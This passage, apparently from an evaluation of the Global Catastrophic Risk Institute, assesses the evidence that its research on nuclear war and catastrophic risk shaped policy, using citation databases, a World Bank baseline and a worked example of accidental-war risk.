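The review has gaps that matter for GCRI. Most research on nuclear war doesn't use the two search phrases or cite the same literature, so nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although GCRI has worked on it since the beginning. The review also lacks blog posts and newspaper articles, because OpenAlex generally doesn't index them.

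A different search would find a different set of papers. CSER compiles a bibliography by searching Scopus for 29 phrases, including "human extinction" and "doomsday", and asking people to judge whether each result is relevant. A paper can be included without using either of the phrases that Jehn and colleagues chose.

CSER built its search on a bibliography in *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilization*, a 2015 report that Baum wrote with Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. Baum's CV lists a $3,000 grant to GCRI for a "Global Challenges Report" from the foundation that published the 2015 report. If this was the same project, a small grant contributed to a tool that other researchers could use for years.

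### How a database finds policy references

Overton is a commercial database of policy documents. It collects reports from the websites of governments, international bodies and think tanks, and searches their footnotes and bibliographies for references to scholarly work. It tries to match each reference to a known publication by title, authors, date or identifier.

Policy documents are harder to process than journal articles because they have no standard reference format, and an official may describe a study without naming it. A database can also miss a document that a ministry never posted or has since taken down. Self-published reports are harder to match because many lack a standard identifier. The Overton database covers documents from think tanks as well as governments, so a high citation total may come entirely from other think tanks.

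There is no public total for GCRI. A researcher with a subscription could get one in a few minutes, but would then have to read each passage to find out how the document used GCRI's work. GCRI's 2013 nuclear paper could appear in at least three ways:

- A passing mention might list it among several studies of nuclear risk.
- A document might use it as a source for a fact, such as how often American operators conferred about possible missile launches.
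- A document might use it as a basis for a recommendation, such as keeping missile submarines farther from the other country's coast.

### The references that are open to inspection

Only one policy reference to a GCRI paper is confirmed, though a full search would probably find more. The table also includes three documents with a possible or indirect connection.

| Issuing body | Document | Connection with GCRI | Classification |
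|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Study of nuclear risk analysis, 2023 | Lists the 2013 paper on accidental nuclear war | Confirmed reference; type of use unclear |
| US Congress | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | Defines the risk in similar words | Possible influence; no confirmed reference |
| RAND | Global catastrophic risk assessment, 2024 | Uses nearly the same definition as the Act | No confirmed reference |
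| NIST | AI risk framework, 2023 | Adopted wording from Barrett's group at Berkeley | Influence on the text, without credit to GCRI |

The National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government, wrote the nuclear study at the request of the Department of Defense. GCRI's paper therefore reached a committee whose readers included the people responsible for American nuclear weapons. But the study's reference list ranges from game theory to the psychology of headaches, and a citation there doesn't show that the committee relied on the paper, or even agreed with it.

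One committee member wrote, in a publication from Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that does a lot of defense work, that Martin Hellman's proposal for such studies "ultimately led to" this one, which Congress had mandated. Hellman is the Stanford professor who heard Barrett's practice talk in 2012. GCRI's paper was an early attempt at the kind of analysis Hellman wanted and may have helped show that it was possible, but the committee member credits Hellman.

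### A baseline from the World Bank

GCRI has only one confirmed policy reference, but many policy reports get no visible attention. Doemeland and Trevino studied 1,611 World Bank policy reports from the fiscal years 2008 to 2012. About 32 percent had no downloads, and only 13 percent had more than 250. The most downloaded, a report on Vietnam, had 2,955.

They found even fewer citations:

| | World Bank policy reports | GCRI works in Baum's record |
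|---|---|---|
| Number of works | 1,201 | 45 |
| Share with no citations | 88% | 4% |
| Average citations | 0.96 | 22 |
| Most citations for one work | 59 | 122 |
| Date of count | Mid-2012 | February 2024 |

The World Bank figures leave out 410 reports that were missing from Google Scholar. If none of those has been cited, the uncited share rises to 91 percent.

GCRI is far ahead on these measures, but the comparison favors it. Most of its works are journal articles, which researchers write for one another and routinely cite. Its works had also had up to 11 years to collect citations, compared with about five for the oldest World Bank reports. The Bank's research publications are a fairer comparison, and an earlier study found that nearly 30 percent of them had no citations.

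Exaly lists 36 citations for GCRI's self-published 2017 survey of projects to build human-level AI, and nine and three for its two self-published 2018 reports on nuclear war. The sample is tiny, but all three reports were cited more than the average World Bank report.

The World Bank objected when news stories implied that nobody used its reports. In *Of report downloads and impact*, it pointed out that a report without downloads had still gone to the government that commissioned it, often by email or on paper. Some of the reports answered narrow technical questions and were never meant for a wide audience. This is a good reply, because a document can matter without leaving any trace in a database. GCRI can't rely on it as much, because most of its papers aren't written for a client.

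### From a citation to actual use

The easiest step to check is whether a paper that cites GCRI also used its work, because anyone can read the citing passage. A paper has used the work if it takes a number, dataset or method from GCRI, but it may not have depended on GCRI at all if it names it in a string of six references.

CSER's bibliography passes this test because it names the report it started from and explains what it used from that report. The food security papers probably pass as a group, though someone would have to read them to see whether they build on GCRI's analysis or cite it as background.

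Authors often thank people whose comments changed a paper, so acknowledgements can show influence that citations miss, including advice from a phone call. Finding the same wording in two documents can also help, if the words are unusual enough.

The 2022 Act's wording is much closer to GCRI's definition of global catastrophic risk than to the most widely cited academic definition. The Act, as quoted in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), refers to events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization". GCRI's definition, as given in CSER's talk announcement, refers to events that could "significantly harm or even destroy human civilization at the global scale". The academic definition, from Bostrom and Ćirković's book, refers to "serious damage to human well-being".

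Whoever drafted the Act may well have seen GCRI's definition, or worked with someone who had. The talk presents a project that GCRI announced in 2015, so its wording is probably older than the Act, and GCRI had been talking to Congress since 2018. However, the similarity could be a coincidence, since there are only a few ways to describe the end of civilization, and no public source shows who supplied the Act's wording. RAND's version, in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), adds no further evidence, because RAND was carrying out the assessment that the Act required and had every reason to follow its definition.

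The congressional staff who wrote the bill could settle the question. An interviewer should ask them where the definition came from before mentioning GCRI, because people who hear a name first may agree just to be helpful. Jared Brown would also be worth asking. He worked with GCRI on the NIST framework, and GCRI's publications page lists his 2020 article on the government's failure to prepare for catastrophes.

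### From use to a changed decision

Even if Congress did borrow GCRI's definition, it would probably have passed the Act with a different one if GCRI's had not been available. Showing that research changed a decision requires some idea of what would have happened without the research.

Drafts are good evidence because they show what an agency intended before it received advice, which makes the NIST case stronger than anything in GCRI's citation record. Testimony from the person who made the decision can be stronger still. According to the National Academies, Mikhail Gorbachev said studies of nuclear winter had informed his work on reducing nuclear arms. His statement carries weight because he made the decision and named the research himself, though he may have been generous to the scientists, and he also had economic reasons to cut weapons.

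Surveys of officials are weaker evidence of policy influence than they appear to be. When the World Bank asked its clients whether its reports and advice had led to a change in policy, regulations or institutions, 77 percent of the answers were yes. But the Bank had answers for only 113 of 210 projects, and the project leaders, who could choose who received the survey, were unlikely to pick officials who had ignored the reports.

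GCRI could measure its policy influence better at little cost. Before each piece of outreach, it could write down what it hopes the official will do, then ask an outsider to interview the official a year later. The interviews could stay confidential, with GCRI publishing only how many decisions changed and how confident the interviewer was. It should also count the cases in which nothing happened.

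### From a changed decision to lower risk

The last step is the hardest, because nobody can observe the risk directly. In GCRI's 2013 model, keeping one country's missile submarines farther from the other's coast cut the median risk of accidental war from 0.9 to 0.5 percent a year. If a government read the paper and did this, the chance of ten years without such a war would rise from about 91 to 95 percent. As with the protests of the 1980s, a peaceful decade would be very weak evidence that the policy had worked.

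Even a century without accidental war would be only modest evidence that the policy worked, because the chance of such a century would be about 41 percent at the higher risk and 61 percent at the lower one.

A model can fill part of the gap by estimating how much a change should matter, but the estimate is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, and some of the most important assumptions in the 2013 model had little evidence to support them.

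Analysts can instead measure factors they have good reason to think affect the risk. They can check whether the submarines moved, how many minutes leaders would have to respond to a warning, or how many months of food a country has stored. Engineers likewise inspect a reactor's backup pumps without waiting for a meltdown. For GCRI, a confirmed change of this kind would be much better evidence than another policy reference, especially if independent experts had also checked whether it might create new dangers.
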